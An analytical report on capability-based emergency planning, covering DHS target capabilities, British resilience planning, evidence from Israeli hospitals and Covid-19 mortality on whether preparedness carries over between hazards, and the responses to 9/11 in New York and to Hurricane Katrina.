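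Communications tasks were easy to merge because responders need to talk to one another whatever has happened. Those in DHS's *Target Capabilities List* (2007) include setting up backup systems, speaking plain English over the radio and connecting different agencies' networks. DHS links communications to every prevention, protection, response and recovery capability. The tasks for mass prophylaxis are more specialized. Staff have to open dispensing sites, send anyone with symptoms elsewhere, check medical histories, hand out the right drug, guard the supply and watch for bad reactions. DHS links this capability to only five others.

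DHS officials told GAO that responders would need to perform about 80% of the tasks regardless of the scenario. That agrees with Quarantelli's view that different kinds of disasters create similar demands. But the 80% is a count of tasks, and some tasks matter more than others. A city that performed all the shared tasks perfectly after an anthrax attack but had no antibiotics would still lose many people it could have saved.

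Grouping capabilities can also hide some of them. The 2007 list, for instance, has no heading for decision authority. In *37 Target Capabilities*, a short summary of that list, clear legal authority appears as an intended outcome only under isolation and quarantine. The list covers command at the scene and in emergency operations centres, but a city could score well on both without having settled who may order drastic steps other than isolation and quarantine.

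### Setting target levels

Planners next attach standards to the headings. By 2007 DHS had done this for some communications tasks. Under its standards, dispatchers should pass an emergency to responders within 60 seconds of classifying the call, and listeners should fully understand 90% of messages. Hand-held radios should work on 95% of the streets in an affected urban area, and staff should be running a backup dispatch centre within an hour of losing the main one. A city could use the same figures for an earthquake or a bombing.

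The cause matters a great deal for mass prophylaxis. DHS took one demanding scenario, the anthrax attack, and assumed it exposed two million people in one metropolitan area. Everyone at risk should get a first supply of drugs within 48 hours of the decision to provide them. DHS calculated that this would take 47 dispensing sites, about one for every 42,500 people. Each site would have to serve nearly 900 people an hour, day and night.

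Even that is very optimistic, because DHS assumed that people would arrive in a constant flow and that every site would always work at full capacity. It also assumed that local medicines would be insufficient and that federal supplies would arrive within 12 hours of a federal decision to send them. If the federal and local decisions came at the same time and the drugs took the full 12 hours to arrive, each site would then need to serve almost 1,200 people an hour.

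DHS states in the same chapter that its analysis "reflects only one of the 15 scenarios". DHS set the level for anthrax, although "mass prophylaxis" sounds like the ability to protect people from any disease. The national stockpile already holds antibiotics that work against anthrax, and DHS assumed that it would hold enough. Antibiotics do not work against viruses, so in an influenza pandemic staff would have nothing to hand out until they had a vaccine or an antiviral drug, though the sites, volunteers and record-keeping would still be useful.

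DHS let towns count on help from their neighbours, their state or the federal government to reach some targets. This is sensible for rare and expensive equipment, but it fails if one emergency strikes several towns that are all relying on the same team.

### Why response overlaps more than prevention

In 2005 GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities applied to both terrorist attacks and natural or accidental disasters, including all 21 for response and all three for recovery. Five of the six specific to terrorism made up the entire prevention category, which included detecting weapons and analysing intelligence. The sixth was protecting critical infrastructure, but GAO doubted that DHS was right to class it as specific to terrorism, since shatterproof glass helps in a storm as well as a bombing.

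Responders mostly saw it the same way. GAO asked police, fire, health and other departments in ten states, though it did not choose them to be representative. On response, 37 of the 54 that answered said terrorist incidents and other disasters were very similar or more similar than different. But on prevention, 29 of 52 said they were very different or more different than similar. One expert described the scene at the Pentagon on 11 September 2001 as five familiar routines at once: a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control.

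This pattern arises because people who prevent an emergency have to act on its cause, while people who respond act on its consequences, and causes differ more from one emergency to the next than consequences do. A surgeon treats a crushed leg in much the same way after a bombing or an earthquake, but a detective who infiltrates a terrorist cell can help prevent only the bombing.

The exact figures deserve less weight because DHS had defined prevention as deterring, detecting and stopping terrorists, which made every prevention capability specific to terrorism. The definition excluded the work of inspectors who find a corroded valve on a chlorine tank, though they also prevent a disaster. A broader definition would probably have included some shared capabilities, such as inspection and monitoring, although inspectors still need to know what they are inspecting.

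The 30 "all-hazards" capabilities are also a mixed group. They include mass prophylaxis, bomb disposal and support for outbreaks of animal disease, which would be of little use to a city after an earthquake. They also include decontamination, which GAO considered all-hazards by definition because DHS had put weapons of mass destruction and ordinary hazardous materials under one heading. GAO showed that few response capabilities are useful only against terrorists, but a rough count from their names suggests that about 20 of the 36 would matter in almost any large emergency. Several of the others could be indispensable in particular scenarios.

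### Spending and measuring

DHS awarded money before planners had measured the gaps, although in theory the measurement comes first. By July 2005 it had awarded state and local governments $11.3 billion over four years, mainly to prepare for terrorism, while the Target Capabilities List was still a draft. In fiscal year 2005 Congress gave almost $2.4 billion to the three largest terrorism-focused grant programmes and about $960 million to all-hazards ones. GAO's figures imply that since 2001 the terrorism funding had grown about eighteenfold and the all-hazards funding about ninefold.

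Much of the terrorism money may still have helped with other emergencies, because a radio bought for a bombing also works in a flood. Local officials looked for purchases with two uses, partly to keep equipment from "rotting on the shelf", as one told GAO. But 37 of 69 departments said they needed more freedom to spend grants on the events they were more likely to face. Bea adds that the 2005 grant rules required exercises funded by certain programmes to be about terrorism. GAO also could not tell how DHS would decide which gaps to close first, since the Council had chosen its scenarios without considering how likely they were.

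DHS had planned since 2004 to measure what states and cities could do. In *Managing Preparedness Grants and Assessing National Capabilities*, Jenkins (2012) told Congress on GAO's behalf that DHS still had no working system for this. By then the government had appropriated more than $37 billion for preparedness grants. States were assessing themselves using different data and reporting methods, and officials at FEMA, which had taken over the work, admitted that the results were not readily comparable between states. In 2011 FEMA replaced the target capabilities with a new set of "core capabilities", but as of March 2012 it had not set measurable national requirements for those either.

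Part of the difficulty is that some planning measures don't show a city how far it falls short. The communications chapter of the 2007 list has 18 measures of whether a jurisdiction has planned properly, all of them yes-or-no questions. One is whether "redundant and diverse" systems are available. A city with a few spare radios and a city with a complete second network could both answer yes. The chapter's performance targets are more precise, but a city can check those only in a demanding exercise or a real emergency.

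This doesn't show that the $37 billion was wasted, but it does mean that nobody could say how much preparedness the money had bought. A House committee complained about this, and Congress then appropriated $1.28 billion less for FEMA's preparedness grants in 2012 than the president had requested. The inability to measure results is a particularly serious failure for capability-based planning, because measurement is its main advantage over an ordinary all-hazards plan.

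### How Britain does it

British planners start from a wider range of events, including floods, accidents and attacks. In the classified National Security Risk Assessment, departments estimate the likelihood and impact of each serious risk over the next two to five years. For each risk, they also write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst version of the event they consider plausible. The government publishes much of the assessment in its National Risk Register.

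Officials then use the worst cases to produce a common set of figures, the National Resilience Planning Assumptions. If the worst plausible flood would displace more people than any other risk, planners would use it to decide how much emergency shelter the country needs, and the same shelter would be available after an explosion. The government checks its 23 response capabilities against these assumptions in the National Capabilities Assessment. It also keeps plans for specific threats. The Resilience Action Plan (UK Government, 2025) assigns a lead department to plan for each risk in the risk assessment, and justifies the common capabilities because "we cannot perfectly predict how risks will unfold".

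The 2026 assessment was the first that the government had red-teamed, meaning that a separate group was set up to look for weaknesses in the work. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report from the Cabinet Office, mentions "systemic findings" that officials are now addressing, but does not describe them. The assessment is internal, so outsiders cannot judge whether British officials have solved the measurement problem that American officials could not. In 2025 the government acknowledged that it had no common method for measuring national resilience as a whole, and promised to develop one.

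Officials have also been assessing the local partnerships of councils and emergency services that handle most emergencies. They began with three generic capabilities: evacuation and shelter, community resilience, and local coordination. Most of those they have added since are named after particular problems, such as animal disease, fuel disruption, cyber and flood response. So part of Britain's capability list is a list of threats. That may be the right choice when a threat needs its own equipment, but it brings back the worry about threats that are missing from the list.

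The Cabinet Office is also reviewing how it assesses risks, including whether to consider several scenarios for each one. It will start applying the lessons in 2027. With a single worst case, planners know how large an event to prepare for but have only one picture of how it might unfold. Before Covid-19, they pictured a pandemic as influenza.

### Do capability lists free planners from their scenarios?

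The American record suggests that the choice of scenarios affects some steps of the procedure more than others, and affects the names on the list least. If the Council had replaced half its terrorist attacks with floods, train crashes and refinery fires, DHS would still have listed communications, evacuation and medical surge, but the prevention category would have looked very different. The list also had no separate category for mitigation, which is lasting work done before a disaster to reduce the damage, such as adopting stricter building codes. By 2011 FEMA had made mitigation one of its main categories.

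Target levels depend much more on the scenarios. Planners set each level by the most demanding event they have considered, so one hurricane with a million evacuees is enough to keep the evacuation target high, even if a dozen other scenarios are terrorist attacks. Targets end up too low when the most demanding event is missing or too mild. Bea's table gives the economic damage from the Category 5 hurricane as "millions of dollars", and Bea warned in March 2005 that the projected losses were too vague for communities to test themselves against. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion of damage later that year.

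Spending followed the scenarios' emphasis most closely, with about three-quarters of the 2005 grant money going to terrorism-focused programmes. The scenarios probably did not cause this, since Congress and the president had independently asked for a special emphasis on terrorism. But because the scenarios shared that emphasis, they gave officials no reason to question it.

Old scenarios can also influence a list long after planners stop consulting them. DHS was still using the original 15 scenarios when it issued the 2007 edition of the list, two years after Katrina. When FEMA changed to core capabilities, *Crosswalk of Target Capabilities to Core Capabilities* matched all 37 old entries to new ones, although a few did not fit neatly. Officials could therefore keep the old contents under new names without asking which scenarios they came from.

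Even communications, the most general capability on the list, reflects the particular disasters planners had in mind. The only computer scenario among the 15 was an attack on financial systems with no casualties, and none of the 37 headings is about restoring failed software. The 2007 target requires staff to be at work in a second dispatch centre within an hour of losing the "primary site", which is what a city needs after a fire or an earthquake. A city could meet that target with a second centre that runs the same software as the first, but a faulty update would then disable both. The 2026 National Risk Register covers "digital resilience failure", which now gives British planners a reason to check for this.

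## Does readiness for one emergency carry over to another?

GAO counted how many listed capabilities different emergencies share, but that count doesn't show whether a hospital that copes well with a bombing would also cope with a chemical leak. To find out, researchers need to measure how ready organisations are for different emergencies, or how well they handled real ones, and they have few measurements of either kind.

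### How little anyone has measured

Challen, Lee and colleagues (2012), in *Where is the evidence for emergency planning*, searched two decades of academic writing on health emergencies and found more than 1,500 relevant publications. More than a quarter were commentaries or editorials, two were randomised trials, and 362 were event reports, which describe what happened in a particular disaster. These reports can contain useful detail, but they rarely show whether preparation helped, because nobody knows how the same hospital would have done without it.

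Nobody can assign disasters at random, and Challen and colleagues think trials are impractical except in narrow areas such as brief psychological help for survivors. For *The evidence base of primary research in public health emergency preparedness* (2015), Khan, Fazli and colleagues set aside anecdotal reports and looked only for research that evaluated something or derived standards by a clear method. They started with 3,015 citations and finished with 58 studies, most of them surveys.

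Five years later, the National Academies' *Evidence-Based Practice for Public Health Emergency Preparedness and Response* (2020) still called the research "overwhelmingly descriptive", with few or no studies of impact for most practices. The US government had spent at least $1.6 billion a year since 2004 developing drugs, vaccines and similar products for emergencies. By one estimate, research on how to hand them out received just over $100,000 in the ten years to 2017. Planners who set targets for mass prophylaxis therefore had very little research on which ways of running a dispensing site work.

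### Twenty-four Israeli hospitals

The most direct evidence on carry-over comes from Israel, where hospitals follow common principles for every hazard. In *Evidence-based support for the all-hazards approach to emergency preparedness*, Bruria Adini and colleagues compared how ready 24 general hospitals were for three kinds of emergency: mass-casualty events (mostly injuries, as after a bombing), toxic events such as a chemical release, and biological events such as a pandemic or an anthrax attack.

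With the help of 229 experts, the researchers drew up 490 parameters that an inspector could check. Of these, 239 were common to all three emergencies, 67 applied only to mass-casualty events, 78 only to toxic events and 106 only to biological ones. The parameters included whether the emergency department had at least 15 protective masks immediately available and whether 70% of its staff had taken the training programme for toxic events. A team of 16 evaluators from the health ministry and the military's Home Front Command read each hospital's written procedures and then visited the hospital. At least two of them rated each component independently, and they rarely disagreed.

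Hospitals' scores ranged from 32 to 100, and those that ranked high for one kind of emergency tended to rank high for the others. The correlation was 0.55 between mass-casualty and toxic events, 0.54 between mass-casualty and biological events, and 0.46 between toxic and biological events. A correlation of 1 would mean that the hospitals ranked in the same order for both kinds of emergency, and 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated. These correlations are moderate, so knowing a hospital's rank for mass-casualty events would help someone guess its rank for biological events, but the guess would often be wrong.

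Adini and colleagues also divided readiness into four components and tested whether a hospital's score on each component for one emergency correlated with its total score for that emergency and for the other two. Each component therefore had three possible correlations within the same emergency and six across emergencies.

| Component | Significant links with the same emergency (of 3) | Significant links with a different emergency (of 6) | Correlations across emergencies, where significant |
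|---|---|---|---|
| Training and drills | 3 | 6 | 0.44–0.57 |
| Written procedures | 2 | 3 | 0.44–0.58 |
| Staff knowledge | 1 | 3 | 0.44–0.62 |
| Equipment and infrastructure | 2 | 1 | 0.51 |

Drills showed the clearest carryover between emergencies. Hospitals that trained well for any one of the three emergencies tended to be better prepared for the other two. Equipment for toxic events, such as protective gear and decontamination sites, was linked only to readiness for toxic events. Biological equipment was the only equipment linked to readiness for a different emergency, mass-casualty events, perhaps because ventilators are useful in both.

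The researchers conclude that procedures and drills improve readiness for different emergencies more than knowledge or equipment does. Their figures support this for drills, but procedures for one emergency were linked to readiness for others no more often than knowledge was. Knowledge also seems to carry over better from mass casualties to toxic events than the reverse. Staff who knew how to handle mass casualties tended to work in hospitals that scored higher on readiness for every emergency studied, whereas knowledge of toxic events was not associated with any of the three readiness scores. That would make sense if chemical expertise builds on ordinary casualty care.

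### What else could explain the hospital results?

If the 239 shared parameters counted towards all three scores, the scores would correlate by construction. The paper does not state whether they did. If they did, the mass-casualty score would contain 306 parameters and the toxic score 317, with 239 in common. If every parameter had equal weight and varied independently, these two scores would correlate at about 0.77, even if preparing for one emergency did nothing for the other. The other two pairs would correlate at 0.72 to 0.74.

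The real correlations are well below that, which suggests that the shared parameters were either left out of the separate scores or hardly varied between hospitals. *Maintaining Preparedness to Severe Though Infrequent Threats* (Siman-Tov, Davidson and Adini, 2020), which followed the same inspection programme for ten years, describes the toxic-event assessment as having 83 benchmarks. That is close to the 78 parameters specific to toxic events and far from 317. So the correlations are probably not an artefact of shared items, though only the original scoring files could settle this.

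Good management is harder to rule out as an explanation. A well-run hospital may hold more drills, write better procedures and train its staff more thoroughly for every emergency, even if preparing for one does not help with the others. Adini and colleagues acknowledge that strong leadership could be the common cause, and that they have not shown how far preparing for one emergency improves readiness for another.

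How well a hospital is managed could even explain the difference between drills and equipment. According to Siman-Tov and colleagues, the health ministry checks equipment every year but training only every two years, and it can stop a hospital that fails a vital benchmark from admitting patients. In the first round of toxic-event inspections, equipment scores averaged 95 out of 100 and differed little between hospitals (a standard deviation of 4), while training scores averaged 74 and varied much more (a standard deviation of 22). If the ministry makes every hospital buy masks, a hospital's stock of masks is a poor sign of how well it is run, and the amount it drills is a better one. The pattern in the table could then appear even if the drills taught no skills that were useful in a different emergency.

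The sample also included only 24 hospitals, so a measured correlation of 0.55 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. The inspectors scored preparations rather than results, so the study can't show whether the high-scoring hospitals would have saved more patients. Some of the training parameters were largely administrative, such as whether the hospital had defined which medical staff must attend the biological course.

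Israel's policy probably helped too. The ministry tells hospitals to use similar admitting sites in every emergency, send staff to the same post where possible, and include generic modules in all training. A nurse who practises at the same post for a bombing and for a chemical leak has less to relearn. Drills might carry over less in a country where hospitals keep a separate plan and team for each hazard.

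A health ministry could test this much better by choosing at random which hospitals hold extra chemical drills in a given year, then giving every hospital an unannounced epidemic exercise and comparing the two groups. Random choice would keep good management from biasing the comparison, because well-run hospitals would be equally likely to be in either group. Israel already has the inspectors and benchmarks to do this.

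### Did better-prepared countries do better against Covid-19?

Covid-19 gave researchers data on deaths, which the hospital study lacked. In October 2019, just before the pandemic, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index with the Economist's research arm. It scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to handle disease outbreaks, in six categories: prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment". The last covers broader conditions such as effective government, infrastructure and public confidence.

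Early in the pandemic, countries rated better prepared for health emergencies tended to have slightly more Covid-19 deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, which used deaths up to July 2020, found a weak positive correlation of 0.31 between a country's score and its deaths per million. *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role in Shaping National COVID‑19* (Prasiska, Osei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 studies of mortality and found that higher scores went with higher mortality in seven of them.

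Part of the problem was that the result depended on when deaths were measured. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) found that among the larger European Union countries and the UK, higher scores went with higher death rates early in the pandemic (a correlation of +0.52). There was no correlation by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 higher scores went with lower death rates (−0.55).

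Uneven counting of deaths was probably a bigger problem. A country with good laboratories and registries records more of its Covid-19 deaths, and the same laboratories raise its index score. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, compared reported deaths with estimates of the true number. They calculated that high-income countries had recorded about 75% of their Covid-19 deaths, and sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. High-scoring countries also tend to have older populations, and age was the strongest risk factor for dying of the disease.

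Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries. They used excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, the deaths above the number expected in normal times, because these depend less on who was tested. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number of Covid-19 deaths it would have had if each of its age groups had died at the American rate. A country with 15,000 excess deaths, where American rates imply 10,000, has a comparative mortality ratio of 1.5.

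Adjusting for age reversed the correlation between scores and excess mortality, from +0.11 to −0.39. After a further adjustment for income per head, each additional 5 points on the index was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower, a difference of about 12% of the population-weighted world average of 1.79. The 95% confidence interval is −0.35 to −0.08 in the abstract and −0.37 to −0.06 in the main text, but both exclude zero.

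But this depends on whose estimates of excess deaths are right. Ledesma and colleagues found the association using figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, but it disappeared when they used figures from the World Health Organization (WHO) or The Economist. The estimates differ most for countries with low scores, where the IHME's are generally two to three times the WHO's. The researchers prefer the IHME's because they think the others rely too heavily on reported deaths, and a post-mortem survey in Zambia found about ten times as many Covid-19 deaths as the official count. That is a reasonable argument, but the IHME's figure for almost every country in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia comes from a statistical model. If the model's inputs overlap with what the index measures, some of the association could come from the model. Three of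 the eight authors work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped to create the index.

The United States shows how much the index leaves out. It had the highest score of any country, but 62 countries had lower comparative mortality, according to the GHS Index website. Ledesma and colleagues blame conflicting state policies, mixed public messages, and rules that delayed early testing. The index relies mostly on public documents to measure what a country has available, and a government can have laboratories and plans without using them well. A published plan may also be for the wrong disease, as Britain's influenza plan was.

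### Islands and rich countries

Among 145 non-island countries and territories, each additional 5 points on the index was associated with about 27 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people in 2020 and 2021, after adjustment for age and income, but there was no clear relationship among 49 islands. Islands scored slightly lower on average (35 against 39), yet their average excess mortality was 59 per 100,000, compared with 155 elsewhere.

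The likely reason is that many islands could close their borders and keep the virus out while they waited for vaccines. The general index barely measured this specific ability, which may have mattered more than the rest of a country's preparations. In line with international rules, its designers even gave higher marks to countries that had not restricted trade and travel because of disease. Closing borders does little against an earthquake, and it works against a virus only if officials act before many people are infected.

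Wealth is harder to separate from preparation. In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Journal of Global Health, 2026), Jang, Choi and colleagues avoided the dispute over modelled deaths by using only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records and index scores. Across all 59, countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But within the advanced economies, and within the emerging ones, the relationship was no longer statistically significant in most years. Advanced economies averaged 58 on the index and emerging ones 47, so much of the apparent benefit of preparation may have come from wealth.

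The comparison is not decisive, because splitting 59 countries into two groups leaves few in each, with a narrower range of scores, which makes a real effect harder to detect. The sample also leaves out most poor countries, where extra preparation might help most. Still, it is plausible, as Jang and colleagues suggest, that the index works better as a sign of a country's broader capacity than as a predictor of deaths among similar countries.

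Headley, Kim and Tozan (2025), in *Countries’ progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience*, used a different outcome, the share of children who received their routine vaccines. This is closer to the question of carry-over because it reflects whether a health system could keep up its ordinary work during an emergency. They compared changes within countries before and after 2020, which removes any fixed differences between countries. Between 2015–2019 and 2021, average coverage fell by 4.1 percentage points in countries scoring below 57 and by 0.7 points in the 22 countries scoring 57 or more.

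Adjusting for region and income group reduced the advantage in 2021 from 3.4 points to 1.2. The adjusted advantage averaged 0.9 points over 2020 to 2022. There are reasons to be cautious about even this smaller advantage. Headley and colleagues found the threshold of 57 by trying every cut-off from 0 to 100 and taking the lowest that showed a protective effect, which makes a chance finding more likely. Nineteen of the 22 countries above the threshold are high-income. The strongest protective effect they report was for a country's "environmental risks", which a health ministry can do little about.

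### Which preparations seem to carry over

The Global Health Security Index measures general capacity for biological threats, not for all hazards, so a country could score well without being able to rescue anyone from a collapsed building. Even if the Covid-19 evidence were much stronger, it would show only that broad preparation against disease helps with a particular disease, not that preparing for floods helps in an epidemic. The best evidence on that kind of carry-over still comes from the 24 Israeli hospitals.

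The risk environment, the category of the index least concerned with disease, has the most consistent link to survival. It was the only category still associated with lower mortality when Ledesma and colleagues switched to the WHO's and The Economist's estimates. In Jang and colleagues' analysis of 2021, only the risk environment and early detection were statistically significant. An effective government that people have confidence in would probably help in any emergency. But emergency planners cannot create one, and a country that has one is likely to have many other advantages.

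Drills are the most likely of the ordinary preparations to carry over, because staff in any drill practise calling in colleagues, sorting patients and passing on information. In country data, Ledesma and colleagues found no statistically significant association between the indicator for exercising response plans and mortality. This is weak evidence against drills, because a national score compiled from public documents is a poor measure of how well anyone rehearsed.

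Knowledge and procedures seem to carry over in part, but less so the more they deal with a specific hazard. Written procedures for toxic events were associated with readiness for toxic events alone, and the same was largely true of the equipment they describe. Early detection of disease looks valuable, but laboratories that can identify a virus would do little for a city after an earthquake.

The main evidence that equipment does not carry over is what the equipment is for. A decontamination shower, for example, has few uses in an epidemic. The correlations are weaker evidence because they are hard to interpret when nearly every hospital has nearly full marks. Hospital managers who vary the scenario in their drills can reasonably hope for some benefit in emergencies they have not rehearsed, but they still need to count the masks for each hazard separately, because a good record in other drills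 is no evidence that the masks are there.

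## What happened in New York in 2001 and New Orleans in 2005?

The Israeli inspectors scored hospitals' preparations, and the Covid-19 studies compared whole countries, so neither shows how plans and generic capacity work during an emergency. Two American disasters show more. On 11 September 2001, hijackers flew airliners into the twin towers of the World Trade Center in New York, an attack for which the city had no matching plan. On 29 August 2005, Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast and flooded New Orleans, a disaster that officials had rehearsed the year before. New York's response went better in several ways. But specific preparation helped a good deal there, and officials in New Orleans never had the means to carry out the plan they were writing, so the contrast is weak evidence that detailed plans matter little.

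### New York loses its command centre

New York had practised for many other emergencies. In 1996 Mayor Rudolph Giuliani created an Office of Emergency Management to write joint plans for the city's agencies and run drills. In *Opening Remarks Before the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks*, its director, Richard Sheirer (2004), described plans for events ranging from coastal storms to biological attacks. A hearing transcript published by the news site Gotham Gazette also lists chemical attacks, attacks on public transport, blackouts, building collapses and plane crashes. The questioner noted that none of the listed exercises dealt with another al-Qaeda attack on the city.

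The office ran large emergencies from an operations centre on the 23rd floor of 7 World Trade Center, beside the towers. Staff left it that morning after hearing that a third plane might be on its way, and the building collapsed in the afternoon. According to *Heroism and Horror*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's official report, the city had no backup site, but Giuliani told a Commission hearing (2004) that the Police Academy was the designated backup. Either way, staff had to turn the academy's library into a command centre that day. Sheirer says they set up phone lines, computers and room for more than 30 agencies in about two and a half hours.

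The library was too small, so they moved again, to Pier 92, a cruise-ship pier on the Hudson River. The city had planned a bioterrorism drill there for 12 September, and Giuliani testified that officials chose the pier because the equipment was already in place and hundreds of people had come for the drill. The new centre was more than twice the size of the lost one. Sheirer says it was working within 36 hours, but Giuliani says it took three days.

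Preparing for one specific threat had therefore helped the city in a quite different emergency, but only to a limited extent. James Kendra and Wachtendorf report in *Creativity in Emergency Response to the World Trade Center Disaster* that emergency managers still had to bring in or arrange computers, printers, desks and even carpet. The drill mainly provided a large space and a group of responders who were ready to work in it. A flood drill would have provided the same, and without any drill the city would probably have found another large building, but more slowly.

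### The boats

The attack closed the subway, and many people who fled south from the towers were trapped at the water's edge. Ferries, tugs, dinner-cruise boats and private craft picked them up. Some captains came on their own initiative, and others answered a Coast Guard call for all available boats. They moved several hundred thousand people in about ten hours. Power & Motoryacht's *Excerpt from American Dunkirk* (2021), taken from a book by Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf, gives estimates from 300,000 to 500,000. According to PortSide NewYork's *911 maritime response*, the Coast Guard later preferred 750,000.

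Nobody had a plan for evacuating Manhattan by water on that scale. One Coast Guard officer called the operation "ad hoc", while another said it extended an existing rescue plan for an accident involving thousands of ferry passengers. Officials could also draw on plans for OPSAIL 2000, a gathering of tall ships in the harbour the year before, but most of the captains had never heard of either plan.

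### What made improvisation possible

Kendra and Wachtendorf belonged to the Disaster Research Center, where Quarantelli and Dynes had done much of their work. The centre's researchers arrived in New York two days after the attack and spent more than 750 hours observing the response. The two later interviewed 100 people who took part in the boat evacuation. Kendra and Wachtendorf define improvisation as reworking what people already know in new ways under severe time pressure, and they think it depends heavily on preparation. In *Improvisation, Creativity, and the Art of Emergency Management* (2007), they argue that having to improvise isn't a sign of bad planning, because plans are only "hypotheses" about the future.

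The harbour had a lot of spare capacity that morning, partly because the attack had stopped normal business. One dinner-cruise company had four boats that could each carry between 150 and 600 passengers. The boats were stocked with food for trips that had just been cancelled, so they later served as canteens for firefighters. University of Delaware's *On 9/11, America's Dunkirk* (2016) describes how a fireboat returned to service after the city had retired it as obsolete and volunteers had restored it. Crew were scarcer than boats, and one captain left the dock with help from a couple of foreign tourists who had never worked on a boat.

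Relationships mattered more on land. City agencies had got to know one another through frequent drills and through preparing for the "millennium bug", the date fault that many people expected to disable computers on 1 January 2000. Wachtendorf and Kendra argue in *Improvising Disaster in the City of Jazz*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), that officials could therefore rebuild the operations centre without a contingency plan, because they already agreed on what it was for and who should be in it. Relationships also helped with clearing the debris, which nobody had planned either. City officials called on contractors they knew from routine work, and those contractors called on others.

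Although the evacuation was new, most people also did jobs they had practised, such as steering a ferry, loading passengers and directing harbour traffic. In *Are we prepared for another 9-11?* (2011), Kendra adds that seafarers have to be alert for surprises in their ordinary work, and that this experience carried over to the evacuation.

Finally, people near the scene could make decisions. The Coast Guard let its inspectors judge whether a boat could carry more passengers than its certificate allowed. Michael Day, a Coast Guard lieutenant, went further and had several expensive yachts towed out of a marina to make room, without knowing what permission he needed. When someone objected that crews were refuelling without a permit, Day cited a "hierarchy of laws doctrine" that he had just made up, and the objector accepted it.

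This worked because the decisions were small and mostly easy to undo, and because few people wanted to argue. That makes it weaker evidence that officials can improvise decision authority in general. For example, an operator asked to shut down a power station would probably want to see a law authorizing the order.

Improvisation also caused problems. Construction supervisors who had too few security badges sent 20 workers into a building, then had one of them carry all the badges back out to bring in 19 more. This got the work done but defeated the purpose of the badges. At the Pentagon, which hijackers also attacked that morning, a local review found that units arriving without being asked made command harder and put other responders in more danger.

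The boat evacuation is also limited as evidence. Kendra and Wachtendorf chose a success and interviewed people who took part, so they cannot say how often similar efforts fail. Most of the passengers had already escaped the immediate danger, and nobody knows how many would have died without the boats.

### Inside the towers

Specific preparation mattered more inside the towers. After terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, occupants took more than four hours to get out, many through dark, smoky stairwells. The Port Authority, which owned the complex, then spent an initial $100 million on improvements, including better power supplies, stairwell markings and safety staff. It also held fire drills at least twice a year. In 2001 both towers fell within 102 minutes of the first impact, but the great majority of civilians below the impact zones escaped. Some told the Commission that the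 changes had helped them greatly. The improvements don't fully explain the escape, because the towers held fewer people than on a busy working day.

The preparations had gaps that nobody could fill in time. The Port Authority had no procedure for rescuing people above a fire. Some occupants remembered that helicopters had lifted people from the roof in 1993, but the Port Authority had never told them that the roof doors were locked and rooftop rescue was not part of the plan.

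Emergency telephone operators told many callers to stay where they were, which is the standard advice for fires in tall buildings. The advice is sensible for most skyscraper fires, which stay on a few floors. Fire chiefs in the North Tower quickly decided that everyone should leave, but nobody told the operators. Some operators departed from the rules and told callers to get out if they could. The fire and police departments also had not prepared to coordinate fully in a major incident, despite the city's joint drills. In *Analysis*, another part of its report, the Commission describes the responders and occupants as unprepared "in terms of both training and mindset".

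New York's generic capacity therefore helped most around the edge of the disaster and in the days that followed. It did much less for people who needed a specific instruction or rescue within an hour.

### The hurricane that officials had rehearsed

In July 2004 FEMA brought federal, state and local officials together in Louisiana to plan for an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, the slow-moving storm pushed water over the levees and flooded New Orleans 10 to 20 feet deep. More than a million people left the area, and planners estimated that about 60,000 died. GAO's Jenkins (2006), in *Emergency Preparedness and Response*, called the exercise "remarkably prescient" about the problems a flooded New Orleans would create.

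Pam was more a planning workshop than a drill. Officials worked in groups on search and rescue, medical care, shelter and other tasks, and left with parts of a draft plan. They were still developing the plan and acting on it when Katrina arrived 13 months later. For example, they had described the need for transport but had not secured the buses.

Katrina killed more than 1,000 people, but far fewer than Pam's planners had projected, partly because most people with cars got out. This part of the evacuation used residents' own vehicles, and officials had recently tested it in a real storm. After long jams during Hurricane Ivan in September 2004, Louisiana had revised its plan for using both sides of the motorways for outbound traffic, and the new arrangement worked well.

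### Why the response to Katrina failed

A House of Representatives select committee (*A Failure of Initiative*), the Senate's homeland-security committee (*A Nation Still Unprepared*) and the White House each reported on an official inquiry in 2006. They disagreed about whom to blame but described many of the same failures.

The most basic was transport. Tens of thousands of people remained in New Orleans, many without cars. Mayor Ray Nagin did not order everyone to leave until the day before landfall. Louisiana's transport secretary had accepted responsibility in April 2005 for arranging evacuation transport, but the Senate committee found that his department had done nothing to prepare. Floodwater then ruined many of the city's buses. The SSRC essay, which relies on early press reports, adds that other buses were available but had no drivers. It also reports that Amtrak said someone had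 turned down its offer of a train, and that Nagin said he had never heard about the offer. After the storm, FEMA promised 500 buses, but according to the Senate committee it did not ask the federal transport department for them until early Wednesday, two days after landfall. They did not arrive in large numbers until Thursday.

Katrina also destroyed much of the communications network. The White House counted 38 emergency call centres out of action and more than three million telephone lines cut. Jenkins notes that even perfectly compatible radios would have been of limited use, because the transmission towers had failed and the satellite phone lines were saturated. Before Katrina, American officials had worked mostly on helping different agencies talk to one another, which is a different problem from having no working network.

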